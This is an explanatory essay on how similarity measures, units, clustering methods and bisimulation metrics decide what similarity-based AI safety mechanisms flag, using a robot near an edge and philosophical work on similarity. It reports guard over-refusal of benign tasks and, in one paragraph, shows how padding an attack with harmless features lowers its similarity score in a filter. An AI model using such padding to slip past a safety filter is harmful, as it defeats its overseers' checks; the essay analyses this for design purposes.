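# How the choice of similarity measure decides which dangers an AI safety mechanism recognises

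## What does it mean for a safety mechanism to rely on similarity?

A similarity-based safety mechanism is a part of an AI system that judges a new situation by comparing it with recorded situations that someone has marked as safe, dangerous or familiar. It finds the records most similar to the new situation and treats that situation the same way. For example, a robot slows down because its position and speed are close to those it had before an earlier fall, and a chatbot refuses a request because the wording is close to that of a known attack.

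Engineers build safety mechanisms that rely on similarity because nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, and finding the dangers by trial and error is often unacceptable. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent exploring at random must enter an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. For an agent flying a real helicopter, that could mean destroying the helicopter. The mechanism therefore has to judge many unrecorded situations from a few recorded ones, and its judgments depend mostly on what counts as "close".

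Quite different parts of AI safety rely on similarity. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by acting and collecting rewards, can store past states and act cautiously when none is close to the current one. Some proofs of safety also depend on similarity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that a mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a monitor that can raise an alarm when a neural network's internal response to an image is far from its responses to the training images. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests a language-model filter that scores each response by its closeness to the average safe response. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for agents that use software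 tools, which looks up stored attack patterns similar to the incoming request.

### The common template

The agent that García and Fernández designed has all the parts in their simplest form. It keeps a memory of cases. Each case consists of a state (the situation as the mechanism receives it, here a list of sensor values), the action the agent took there, and an estimate of how well things go from that state on. In a new state s, the agent computes the distance from s to every stored state and compares the smallest of these distances with a threshold θ:

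risk(s) = 0 if the smallest distance is below θ, and 1 otherwise.

When the risk is 0, the agent treats the state as known and repeats the action stored with the nearest case, sometimes varying it slightly at random to look for a better one. When the risk is 1, the agent treats the state as unknown and hands control to a baseline controller, a safe but mediocre policy that its designers supplied.

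That function measures unfamiliarity, not danger. García and Fernández add the assumption that no state in the known region ends in damage. Whether this holds depends on choices someone makes before the agent starts acting.

One of them is the representation, the list of numbers that stands for a state. For a robot, it may be a handful of sensor readings. For an image or text, it is usually an embedding, a much longer list that a neural network computes. The four networks in Kadadekar's test turn a response into between 384 and 2,048 numbers. If two situations get the same list, no later step can tell them apart.

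Somebody then has to choose a distance function, the rule that turns two lists into one distance. This is a safer name than "metric", which strictly means a rule that gives zero only for identical points, gives the same answer in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is the familiar example. García and Fernández use it but concede that it does not suit many problems, and they restrict themselves to tasks where it had worked before. Kadadekar's filter and Membrane use cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow from the origin and compares only the angle between two arrows. One minus the cosine is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. For arrows at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance between the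 outer two is 1, but the detour through the middle one adds up to only 0.59.

Finally, granularity is how close two cases must be to count as similar. In García and Fernández's agent, the threshold θ determines this. In other systems, it depends on a radius around each record or the number of groups.

### A robot near an edge

Suppose a robot works on a platform with an unguarded edge. Its representation has two numbers, the distance to the edge in metres and the speed towards it in metres per second. The memory holds two states. In D, a known danger, the robot is 0.5 m from the edge and moving at 2.0 m/s. In S, which is known to be safe, it is 3.0 m away and moving at 0.5 m/s. The robot is now in a new state, X, 2.0 m from the edge and moving at 2.0 m/s.

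The simplest rule, the nearest-neighbour rule, finds the closest stored state and copies its label. X and D have the same speed and differ by 1.5 m in position, so their Euclidean distance is 1.5. X and S differ by 1.0 in position and 1.5 in speed, so their distance is √(1.0² + 1.5²), or about 1.80. D is nearer, so the rule labels X dangerous and the robot brakes.

If a different engineer records the distance to the edge in decimetres and leaves the speed units unchanged, D becomes (5, 2.0), S becomes (30, 0.5) and X becomes (20, 2.0). The distance from X to D is now 15, and the distance from X to S is √(10² + 1.5²), about 10.1. S is nearer, so the same rule with the same memory labels X safe, even though the robot's actual position and speed have not changed.

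The correct label depends on whether the robot can stop within the distance available. A vehicle travelling at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) includes this term in its safe following distance for cars, along with terms for the driver's response time and the braking of the car in front. If the robot brakes at 0.8 m/s² from a speed of 2.0 m/s, it needs 4/1.6 = 2.5 m, but in X it has only 2.0 m. X is therefore dangerous, and the decimetre version has produced a miss, which is a dangerous state that the mechanism treats as safe.

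Changing the unit of one quantity changes how much it weighs against the others. In this example, the label flips once a metre of position counts for more than about 1.34 m/s of speed, so logging the edge distance in feet would also flip it. Metres happen to give the correct label for X at the robot's current braking rate, which the representation does not include. With better brakes, say 1.2 m/s², the robot would stop from X in 1.67 m, and the decimetre label would be correct.

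The same thing happens with real data. *Importance of Feature Scaling*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses a data set of wines in which one chemical measurement runs up to 1,000 and hue only up to 10. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the raw numbers practically ignores hue. When both measurements are rescaled to have the same spread, the classifier draws entirely different boundaries between the wines. Rescaling is a sensible default, and it would get X right here. But the weights it produces depend on which states are in the memory, and the page includes the warning that irrelevant measurements gain influence too.

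Some faults in a representation cannot be fixed by changing the units. Take a fourth state, Y, in which the robot is again 2.0 m from the edge but moves at only 1.0 m/s. It can stop in 0.63 m, so Y is harmless. If the robot had no speed sensor, X and Y would both be represented by the single number 2.0, and no metric or threshold could separate them. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the arrows that represent the states and compares only their directions. It therefore treats X as identical to a state 1.0 m from the edge at 1.0 m/s, even though the robot stops with room to spare from the slower state and goes over the edge from X.

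With edge distance back in metres and Euclidean distance restored, the four states compare as follows.

| State | Edge distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Needs to stop (m) | In fact | Distance from D | Distance from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | dangerous | 0 | 2.92 |
| S | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | safe | 2.92 | 0 |
| X | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | dangerous | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Y | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.63 | safe | 1.80 | 1.12 |

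A fixed radius around D could replace the nearest-neighbour rule, so that the robot brakes whenever its state falls inside the radius. A radius of 1 misses X. A radius of 1.6 catches X without stopping the robot in Y. A radius of 2 catches X but also stops the robot in Y, which is a false alarm because the mechanism treats a harmless state as dangerous.

A radius of 1.6 classifies X and Y correctly, but it misses a robot 2.4 m from the edge moving at 2.0 m/s, which will also go over. That state lies 1.9 from D, farther than the harmless Y, so any radius around D that includes it also includes Y. More records would help, because many small circles can follow a boundary that one large circle cannot, but each new record of danger has to come from a fall, a simulation or somebody's judgement.

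The effect of a larger radius also depends on what the memory contains. Around a dangerous record, a larger radius reduces misses but adds false alarms, while around a safe one, as in García and Fernández's agent, it does the opposite. If the robot stores only S and counts everything within the radius as known, it stops needlessly in Y with a radius of 1, stops only in X with a radius of 1.5, and fails to stop in X with a radius of 2.

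Both errors occur in language-model guards. *LiSA* (2026), a proposal for guards that keep adapting after deployment, says that a single wrongly retrieved memory can cause a privacy leak or an unsafe decision to allow something, which is a miss. Choi and colleagues found false alarms when they ran earlier memory-based guards on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks for agents with benign counterparts. The guards refused between 28 and 53 per cent of the benign tasks. A guard that refused everything would never miss an attack, so a low miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Kadadekar therefore sets the filter's threshold so that about one unsafe response in twenty gets through, and counts how many safe responses the filter accepts.

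### Distances directly, or groups first

The rules above copy a label directly from a stored state to a new one. They differ mainly in how they treat states far from any record. The nearest-neighbour rule always returns a label, however far away the nearest record is. A robot 30 m from the edge at 8 m/s needs 40 m to stop, but the rule labels this state safe because it is slightly nearer to S than to D (28.0 against 30.1). A radius around safe records avoids this error, because the state falls outside it and counts as unknown. The monitor in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* works similarly, but it measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image, for some chosen k. With k above 1, one stray training image nearby is not enough for an input to count as familiar.

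Other mechanisms first sort the states into groups and then give every state in a group the same label. A clustering is a grouping that an algorithm computes from the distances between states, and it introduces a dependence that the direct rules do not have. Suppose the robot's log contains D, S, X and Y, only D and S have labels, and the designer asks for two groups.

Single linkage is a clustering method that starts with each state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. It joins X to Y, which are 1.0 apart, then adds S, which is 1.12 from Y, and stops with two groups, leaving D on its own. X counts as safe because it shares a group with S, even though D is the closer labelled state. If the log did not include Y, which is harmless and unlabelled, single linkage would group X with D instead. Y would make no difference under the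 nearest-neighbour rule.

Another standard method, k-means, searches for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between each state and the average of its group. It puts X with D and Y with S, so X counts as dangerous. The total for this grouping is 1.75, against 1.83 for the one that single linkage found. Both methods used the same representation, metric and number of groups. A designer who groups states therefore also has to choose a clustering method, and in this example that choice alone decides whether the robot brakes.

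The mathematical literature on clustering is relevant only to this kind of mechanism. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering function can have three simple properties at once. The theorem does not apply to a nearest-neighbour rule or a fixed radius, because neither computes a clustering. It also does not apply to the filter that Kadadekar tested, which takes the average of a group of safe responses but uses labels supplied in advance, not distances, to decide which responses belong to the group.

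## Is there a correct measure of how similar two states are?

Nearest-neighbour rules, fixed radii and clustering all use a distance between states, and whether the robot near the edge braked depended on the unit in which an engineer had logged one number. No neutral distance follows from the states alone, because by logic alone any two things are equally similar. A measure can rank some pairs as more similar than others only after someone decides which properties matter more. The most promising way to decide is by consequences. If designers can specify how a system moves between states and which outcomes are bad, they can compute a distance under which nearby states have similar prospects.

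### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting the properties that two things share measures their similarity only if somebody restricts the list of properties. Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, showed in 1969 that without such a restriction, any two different things share the same number of properties, so a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

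The proof treats a property as the set of things that have it, so "white" is the set of white things. Among N things there are 2^N possible sets, since each thing is either in a set or out of it. A set that contains two given things can include or leave out each of the other N − 2, so 2^(N−2) sets contain both. That number is the same for any two different things, so every pair shares the same number of properties.

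Three swans, A, B and C, and a duckling, U, can form 16 different sets, including the empty set. If each set counts as a property that its members share, swans A and B share four properties: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, U} and {A, B, C, U}. Swan A and the duckling also share four: {A, U}, {A, B, U}, {A, C, U} and {A, B, C, U}. Counting differences does not distinguish the pairs either, because for any two birds, exactly eight of the 16 sets contain one and not the other.

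Giving some properties more weight than others breaks the tie. Suppose {A, B, C}, the property of being a swan, counts five times and every other property counts once. Then A and B score 8, while A and U score 4. But suppose also that A and U hatched on the north bank of the pond and the other two on the south bank. If {A, U}, the property of hatching on the north bank, is the one that counts five times, A and U score 8, while A and B score 4. Counting shared properties gives no reason to prefer either weighting.

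Most people will reasonably object that many of these sets are only lists, not real properties. It is hard to write a rule that separates the two, because the same facts can be recorded with different properties. Suppose one engineer programs a cleaning robot to record whether a patch of floor is wet and whether it slopes. Another programs it to record whether the patch is wet and whether wetness and slope match (both present or both absent). Each record can be worked out from the other, so both contain the same information.

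| Patch | Wet | Sloping | Answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet slope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wet level floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry level floor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One way to compare two patches is to count the entries in which they differ. With "wet" and "sloping", the dry level floor differs from the wet level floor in one entry and from the wet slope in two. With "wet" and "answers match", it differs from the wet level floor in two entries and from the wet slope in one. If the wet slope is the known danger, the second engineer's robot will treat the dry level floor as more similar to that danger than to the wet level floor next to it.

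"Answers match" seems contrived, but an engineer who started with it would have to define "sloping" as a compound of the other two. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) proves a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and a famous puzzle of the same type, Nelson Goodman's "grue" emerald. An emerald is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the emeralds nobody has examined by then.

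Some measures still work better than others in practice. Wet slopes are more slippery than dry level floors, and a measure can reflect that fact or miss it. The theorem implies that no measure is better than another without some assumption about which states are dangerous. Suppose ten unrecorded states could be safe or dangerous in any combination, with all 1,024 combinations equally likely. Any rule for labelling them, whatever distance it uses, then gets five right on average. A distance does better than guessing only to the extent that the states it places close together are similarly dangerous. In tests on neural networks, the best distance changes with the kind of anomaly.

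### Goodman's case against similarity

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, used the same count as part of a broader attack. He then considered the natural fix of adding up the importance of the shared properties instead of counting them, but replied that importance is "a highly volatile matter". At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where the bags are going and who owns them. Which two bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and when.

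Goodman's other example is more relevant to safety. One glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two are colourless and look most alike, but to someone thirsty, the third is more like the first. A monitor that compared each glass with the water by colour alone would raise a false alarm over the dyed water and miss the acid.

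Even when things are compared on a single measurable quality, there can be more than one legitimate way to order them by similarity. Musical notes, for example, can be compared by pitch. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave above, but it can also seem more like the higher C.

Goodman's argument with the broadest application is about prediction. He was sure that the future would be like the past in some way, but that knowing this doesn't help us predict it. Suppose a few measurements lie on a straight line. The next one might continue the line, but wherever it falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points, so it will be "like" them in that sense. The instruction to treat a new state as its most similar predecessor has the same problem, because it doesn't specify which similarities count. A distance function is one way to specify them.

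Goodman describes three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is common to all three. A mechanism can therefore rate every pair in a group as similar even when the group has no shared property to justify giving it one label.

Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. But the comparison fails because once someone has named the property two things share, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, anyone who knows that the robot near the edge is in danger when its stopping distance is longer than the gap can check that directly, without a memory of earlier falls. Similarity is useful in a safety mechanism when nobody can state the relevant property, but that is also when the choice of measure is hardest to defend.

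### Does it matter that similarity works for people?

People successfully rely on similarity all the time, which suggests that Goodman's attack goes too far. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave an explanation in his 1970 essay "Natural Kinds", and Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints the central passage. Quine wrote that humans are born with a sense of similarity, which natural selection presumably shaped because it fits the regularities of nature well enough to make people's expectations reasonably successful. He added that as science develops, this sense gradually gives way to a standard by which things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine".

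*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) illustrates the evolutionary argument with a snake. A walker who meets an unfamiliar snake should be careful if it looks more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake. Noticing that "snake" rhymes with "snowflake" would not help. People who paid more attention to rhymes than to markings would have been bitten, so we don't need a proof that markings matter more.

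This defence is sound only where there is feedback. A long record of bites can correct a mistaken sense of which snakes are dangerous, but there is no such record for a type of accident that has never occurred, or that destroys the system the first time it happens. A measure that sorts ordinary situations well may therefore still fail to recognise these accidents.

An engineer can also sidestep the philosophical question. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy (the file carries the initials JMC), divides philosophical problems into those that AI must solve and those it must evade, and places this one in the second group. It proposes copying babies, who seem to be born with prejudices about which contrasts matter, and giving the robot a restricted language in which it cannot formulate the awkward properties. This escapes the ugly duckling theorem,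 which needs the full list of properties. But somebody still has to choose the prejudices, and the robot will not notice a danger that its language cannot describe.

Psychologists have studied how people judge similarity, and these judgments do not behave much like distances. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, reported that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. People's judgments may also violate the triangle inequality, which implies that two things close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Jamaica is near Cuba, and Cuba was politically close to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia seemed to have nothing in common. Tversky thought that such examples did not refute the inequality but made it a poor foundation for a theory of similarity.

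Tversky's alternative compares lists of features. If A is the set of features of a, and B the set of features of b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A but not B) − β·f(B but not A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are the weights on the shared features and each side's own features. When α and β differ, the result depends on the direction of the comparison.

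The weights could matter a good deal in a filter that compares requests with known attacks. Suppose a stored attack has three features, and every feature has a prominence of 1. One new request has all three, plus 20 harmless features that an attacker added as padding. Another request is harmless and has one feature of the attack and one of its own. With θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, the padded attack scores 3 − 10 = −7 and the harmless request scores 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the filter scores the harmless request as more similar to the attack. If α is 0, the new request's extra features are not subtracted, and the padded attack correctly scores higher, at 3 against 0.

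Tversky's formula describes a family of scales, and he did not propose one correct setting. The feature lists come from an earlier step, in which a person picks out what is relevant to the task. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of the model, challenges that step. It argues that people identify features by judging what resembles what, so features cannot serve as an independent foundation for similarity. Medin and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Benny Shanon, in which several aunts inspect a newborn nephew and each sees the features of a different ancestor.

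The answer also depends on which alternatives are offered. Medin and colleagues describe a study by Tversky in which participants chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. The study took place during the Cold War, and Poland made people think of political systems, whereas Norway made them think of geography. Similarly, under single linkage, one harmless, unlabelled state changed which group another state belonged to.

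Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is this flexible but deny that it is arbitrary. The shifts are systematic, and the process of comparing two things helps to determine the "respects" in which people compare them. They also think Goodman overlooked how people combine properties. Real judgements involve many properties, and the rule for combining them matters even after someone has chosen the list. Their evidence favours multiplying over adding. Suppose a new state matches a known safe one in nine properties out of ten, and a match scores 1 and a mismatch 0.2. Averaging the scores gives a reassuring 0.92, while multiplying them gives 0.2. If the mismatched property is whether the brakes work, the product is clearly the better guide to whether the new state is safe.

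Their reply shows that psychology can still study similarity. It is less useful to a safety engineer, who needs to know whether similar states are equally dangerous, not whether people's judgements follow a pattern. But people's judgements do improve with knowledge. Medin and colleagues cite research in which physics novices sorted problems by surface features and experts sorted them by the underlying principles. The experts' sorting is an example of Quine's second standard, and it suggests testing similarity without relying on appearance, by checking whether replacing one state with another changes anything that happens afterwards.

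### Measuring similarity by consequences

That test has an exact form for a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. For each action in each state, an MDP specifies a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on the current state and action. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Swapping one for the other would therefore not affect any later reward.

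Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this relation is too strict to be useful. Probabilities usually come from measurement, and two states that differ by a tiny amount in one probability are no longer bisimilar at all. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. With one weight c between 0 and 1, it is

d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of [(1 − c)·|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c·W(P(s, a), P(t, a))]

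R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, on a scale whose highest and lowest values differ by 1. P(s, a) is the list of probabilities for the next state. For each action, the formula compares the two states' immediate rewards and next-state probabilities, and it keeps the action for which the states differ most. Ferns and colleagues suggest that a natural choice for c is the agent's discount factor, the number by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

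W is the Kantorovich distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If the probabilities in P(s, a) are sand piled on the possible next states, W is the least work needed to rearrange the piles to match P(t, a), where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it moves. If one action leads to a pit with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1, and both otherwise lead to a floor, then 0.2 of the sand has to move from the pit to the floor. When the pit and floor are 1 apart, W is 0.2.

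The formula defines the distance d in terms of itself, because W depends on d. The distances can still be computed by starting with all of them at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round takes into account consequences one step further ahead, and after n rounds no distance is off by more than c^n. With c = 0.9, 44 rounds bring every distance to within 0.01 of its exact value.

A robot faces one of two grey tiles that look the same. Tile s covers a pit the robot can't escape, where it gets a reward of −1 at every step. Tile t leads to solid floor, where it gets 0 at every step. Stepping onto either tile gives an immediate reward of 0, and c is 0.9.

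The pit and the floor come first. They differ by 1 in reward, and each leads only back to itself, so

d(pit, floor) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d(pit, floor)

and d(pit, floor) must be 1. The tiles have the same immediate reward, but one leads to the pit and the other to the floor, so

d(s, t) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The two tiles are nearly as far apart as two states can be on a scale from 0 to 1, although a measure that compares camera images would put the distance between them at 0.

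Ferns and colleagues proved a guarantee that no ordinary distance between sensor readings offers. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state if it acts as well as possible. As long as the discount factor is no larger than c, the values of two states s and t differ by at most d(s, t)/(1 − c). With a discount factor of 0.9, the pit has a value of −10, tile s has −9 and tile t has 0. The values of s and t therefore differ by 9, which is exactly the bound, 0.9/0.1. If a new state lies very close to a stored state with a high value, the new state has a high value too.

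The guarantee does not hold in reverse, since states with equal values can be far apart. It also weakens quickly when a designer merges states. If the designer picks some central states and groups everything within ε of each, the simplest bound on the resulting error in value is 2ε/((1 − c)(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. With both c and γ at 0.9, that is 200ε. Values in such a problem span at most 10, so at ε = 0.05 the bound is 10 and rules out no error. Ferns and colleagues also derived a tighter bound from the average distances within each group, and the actual errors in their tests were smaller still.

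Those tests, on a grid of 25 cells, also included a substitute for W that ignores how close the possible outcomes are to one another. It was between 100 and 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high discount factors, as ε grew, it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging the whole grid into one state. So a designer who has decided to compare states by their consequences still has to choose a distance, and that choice can affect which states are merged.

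### The harm has to be in the reward

Suppose the designers of the tile robot reward only deliveries, so the pit earns 0, like the floor. The first equation becomes d(pit, floor) = 0.9 × d(pit, floor), whose only solution is 0, so falling into the pit is equivalent to standing on the floor under this measure. The distance between the tiles is then also 0.

Ferns and colleagues give a more general example with four states. If none of the states has a distinct reward, all four are bisimilar, however differently they are connected. For safety, this is the most serious limit of measuring similarity by consequences, because the measure cannot detect a harm that is missing from the reward, and harms that nobody thought of tend to be missing. The ugly duckling theorem implies that somebody has to choose which properties matter, and here the designers do so through the reward function. This is still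 progress, since people find it easier to say which outcomes are bad than to say how many metres of position equal one metre per second of speed.

However, the mathematics works when R is any bounded number attached to states and actions, not only the reward that the agent pursues. A designer could therefore use a separate record of injuries or damage and leave out deliveries. Two states would then be close when they carried similar risks, even if one was far more profitable.

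Recording a harm is not quite enough, because the numbers also decide how visible it is. Four cases, all with c = 0.9, show how a real difference can shrink:

| Difference between two states | Distance |
|---|---|
| One leads to the pit for certain, the other to the floor | 0.9 |
| One leads to the pit with probability 0.05, the other with probability 0.01 | 0.036 |
| One leads to the pit after 10 forced steps, the other never does | 0.35 |
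| One leads to the pit after 50 forced steps, the other never does | 0.005 |

In the second row, one state is five times as risky as the other, yet a designer who treats states within 0.05 of each other as alike will not distinguish them. A floor with a penalty of 0.04 per step for battery use is farther from the ordinary floor, at 0.04. The distance weights harms by their average effect on reward, which may not be how people want to weigh a rare disaster.

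Giving the disaster a larger penalty helps, but it can hide smaller dangers. If a fall counts as −1,000 per step and a place where the robot gets bumped counts as −1, rescaling the rewards to a range of 1 puts the bumpy place only 0.001 from the safe floor. Any reasonable radius would then group the two together. This is the same problem of units that arose with the sensor readings, but now it affects the reward.

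Distant harms count for less because the formula multiplies by c at each step. A c of 0.99 would put the state 50 steps from the pit at a distance of 0.61 instead of 0.005, but it would also make the guarantee about values ten times looser and require many more rounds of computation. Theorists are also working on versions without discounting, as in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026).

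### Which differences is it safe to ignore?

Bisimulation keeps apart any two states that differ in rewards or transitions. A designer might want to merge more states than bisimulation allows, to save memory or learn from fewer examples. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman unified the many existing proposals for merging states, known as state abstractions, in a single scheme. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) restates the main results for five types of abstraction, listed here from strictest to loosest. Planning means computing a policy from a known model. Q-learning means estimating the value of each action from experience.

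| Merged states must agree on | Does planning give a best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

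Agreement on the best action and its value is enough for planning if the agent always acts well, but a safety mechanism also has to handle agents that don't. Suppose there are two walkways where going straight ahead gives a reward of 0 and leads to safe floor. Stepping sideways gives a reward of −0.1 on both, but on one walkway it leads to more floor and on the other it leads into the pit. The best action and its value are the same, so the fourth type of abstraction merges the walkways. Their bisimulation distance is 0.9, because the formula uses the action with the greatest difference, even if a sensible agent would never choose it. Agents do take such actions, either by accident, when a wheel slips or an estimate is bad, or on purpose while exploring, as García and Fernández's agent did when it varied its stored actions at random.

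The third type, which is based on action values, keeps the walkways apart but can treat a small certain penalty and a small risk of disaster as the same. An action that incurs a penalty of 0.09 and leads to safe floor has a value of −0.09. An action with no immediate penalty but a 1 per cent chance of ending in the pit has the same value, since 0.9 × 0.01 × (−10) is also −0.09. Bisimulation distinguishes the two, though the distance between them is only 0.018.

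Walsh and colleagues show what state abstraction saves and loses in a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action carries a larger penalty as the colour number rises, but it is never the best choice. The abstraction that preserves all action values keeps the colour and both coordinates. The one that preserves the best action and its value drops the colour, so it loses the information about how bad a mistake would be. The one that preserves only the best action also drops a coordinate, and planning with the remaining variables gives a suboptimal policy.

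Exact agreement is rare outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact abstraction doesn't help when no two situations are exactly alike, and they bound the loss from merging states that agree only approximately. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it will almost never be in exactly the same state twice. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), a sequel by Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, extends the bisimulation distance to continuous states like these.

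### When nobody knows the dynamics

All the calculations with tiles assumed that the designer knew where each tile led. Ferns and colleagues likewise work with a fixed, known MDP. Even then, they report that the number of operations grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, and they describe computing every pairwise distance as impractical outside an illustration. Later methods estimate behavioural distances from sampled experience instead, which makes larger problems manageable but requires collecting the samples.

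Someone has to find out that tile s leads to a pit. If the robot has stepped only on tile t, a learned model will probably predict that s leads to the floor too, because the tiles look the same. The estimated distance between them is then 0, and the robot walks into the pit. The measure was supposed to replace similarity of appearance, but the estimate depends on appearance again. Even visiting s may not reveal the danger if it is rare. If stepping on a tile causes a fall once in 1,000 times, 100 trials will show no falls about 90 per cent of the time.

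A similar problem arises when an agent learns a model after somebody has merged the states. Suppose s and t form one group, and the robot has stepped on t 99 times without falling and on s once, where it fell and was rescued. It will estimate a 1 per cent chance of falling for the whole group, although it would always fall on s and never on t. The estimate depends on how often the robot happened to visit each tile, so standard guarantees for learned models do not carry over automatically. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) studies this combination of merging and learning.

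An abstraction taken from earlier tasks may also be inadequate for a new one. Walsh and colleagues propose a deliberately cautious method that keeps a variable if even one earlier task needed it, but they warn that the chosen variables may be insufficient when there were few earlier tasks or the new one is unusual. A robot that had worked only in dry warehouses could reasonably drop the moisture sensor from its representation, and it would then treat the first wet slope like any other slope.

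Even a perfect model is not enough for the robot to identify the tile in front of it. The distance of 0.9 is between two states of the model, and a mechanism can use it only if it can identify the current state, for example from a map or a pressure sensor. With only a camera, the robot gets the same input in both states and has to give the same response. Ferns and colleagues left systems that cannot fully observe their own state to future work. A designer who has a model can still use the distance before deployment to find pairs of states that have very different consequences but produce identical sensor readings. For each such pair, the robot needs another sensor or a reason to stop.

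## What does Kleinberg's impossibility theorem rule out?

Even with a good distance between states, a mechanism that works with groups needs a rule for forming them. Two such rules, single linkage and k-means, formed different groups from the robot's log. Kleinberg proved that every such rule lacks at least one of three properties that most people would want.

The theorem is about clustering functions, which take a set of at least two states and the distances between them and divide the states into non-empty groups, with every state in exactly one group. This division is called a partition. The distance between two different states must be positive and the same in both directions, but it doesn't have to satisfy the triangle inequality. A clustering function gets no information about the states except these distances, so it cannot take into account what the states are or which of them are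 dangerous.

### The three properties

Scale-invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged. If f is the clustering function and d gives the distances, then f(λd) = f(d) for every λ above 0. A designer would want this because converting a log from feet to metres doesn't change the situations it describes.

Scale-invariance covers only changes that multiply every distance by the same factor. It does not cover the change that altered the decision of the robot near the edge, because when an engineer switched one of its two measurements to decimetres, some distances changed more than others. Scale-invariance can also be undesirable when the size of a distance matters. Under the bisimulation distance, two states 0.01 apart have nearly the same prospects, but if they are 0.9 apart, one may lead straight into a pit. A scale-invariant rule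 still groups a log of nearly equivalent states exactly as it would if every distance were 90 times as large.

Richness means that the rule can return any partition, given suitable distances. Four states, for example, have 15 possible partitions, from a single group to four groups of one. Richness is attractive in a safety mechanism because nobody knows beforehand how many kinds of danger a log contains.

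A rule is consistent if it returns the same groups after any distances within groups shrink, any distances between groups grow, and the rest stay the same. If a better sensor changed the distances in this way, it would seem to confirm the old groups, so a designer would not expect the set of dangerous states to change. Consistency would also help with testing, because an engineer could take an example with a known answer, change its distances in the same way, and check that the program still gave that answer.

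Kleinberg's theorem states that for any number of states from two upwards, no clustering function is scale-invariant, rich and consistent.

### Why no rule has all three

*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2017) contains a short proof of the theorem. Suppose a rule is scale-invariant and consistent, and for some distances d₁ it puts all the states in one group. Let d₂ be any other distances between the same states. We can scale up d₁ until its smallest distance is at least as big as the largest in d₂, and by scale-invariance the rule still returns one group. We can then reduce each distance until it matches d₂. All of these distances lie within the one group, so by consistency the rule still returns one group. A rule that puts all the states in one group for some distances therefore does so for all distances,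 so it cannot be rich.

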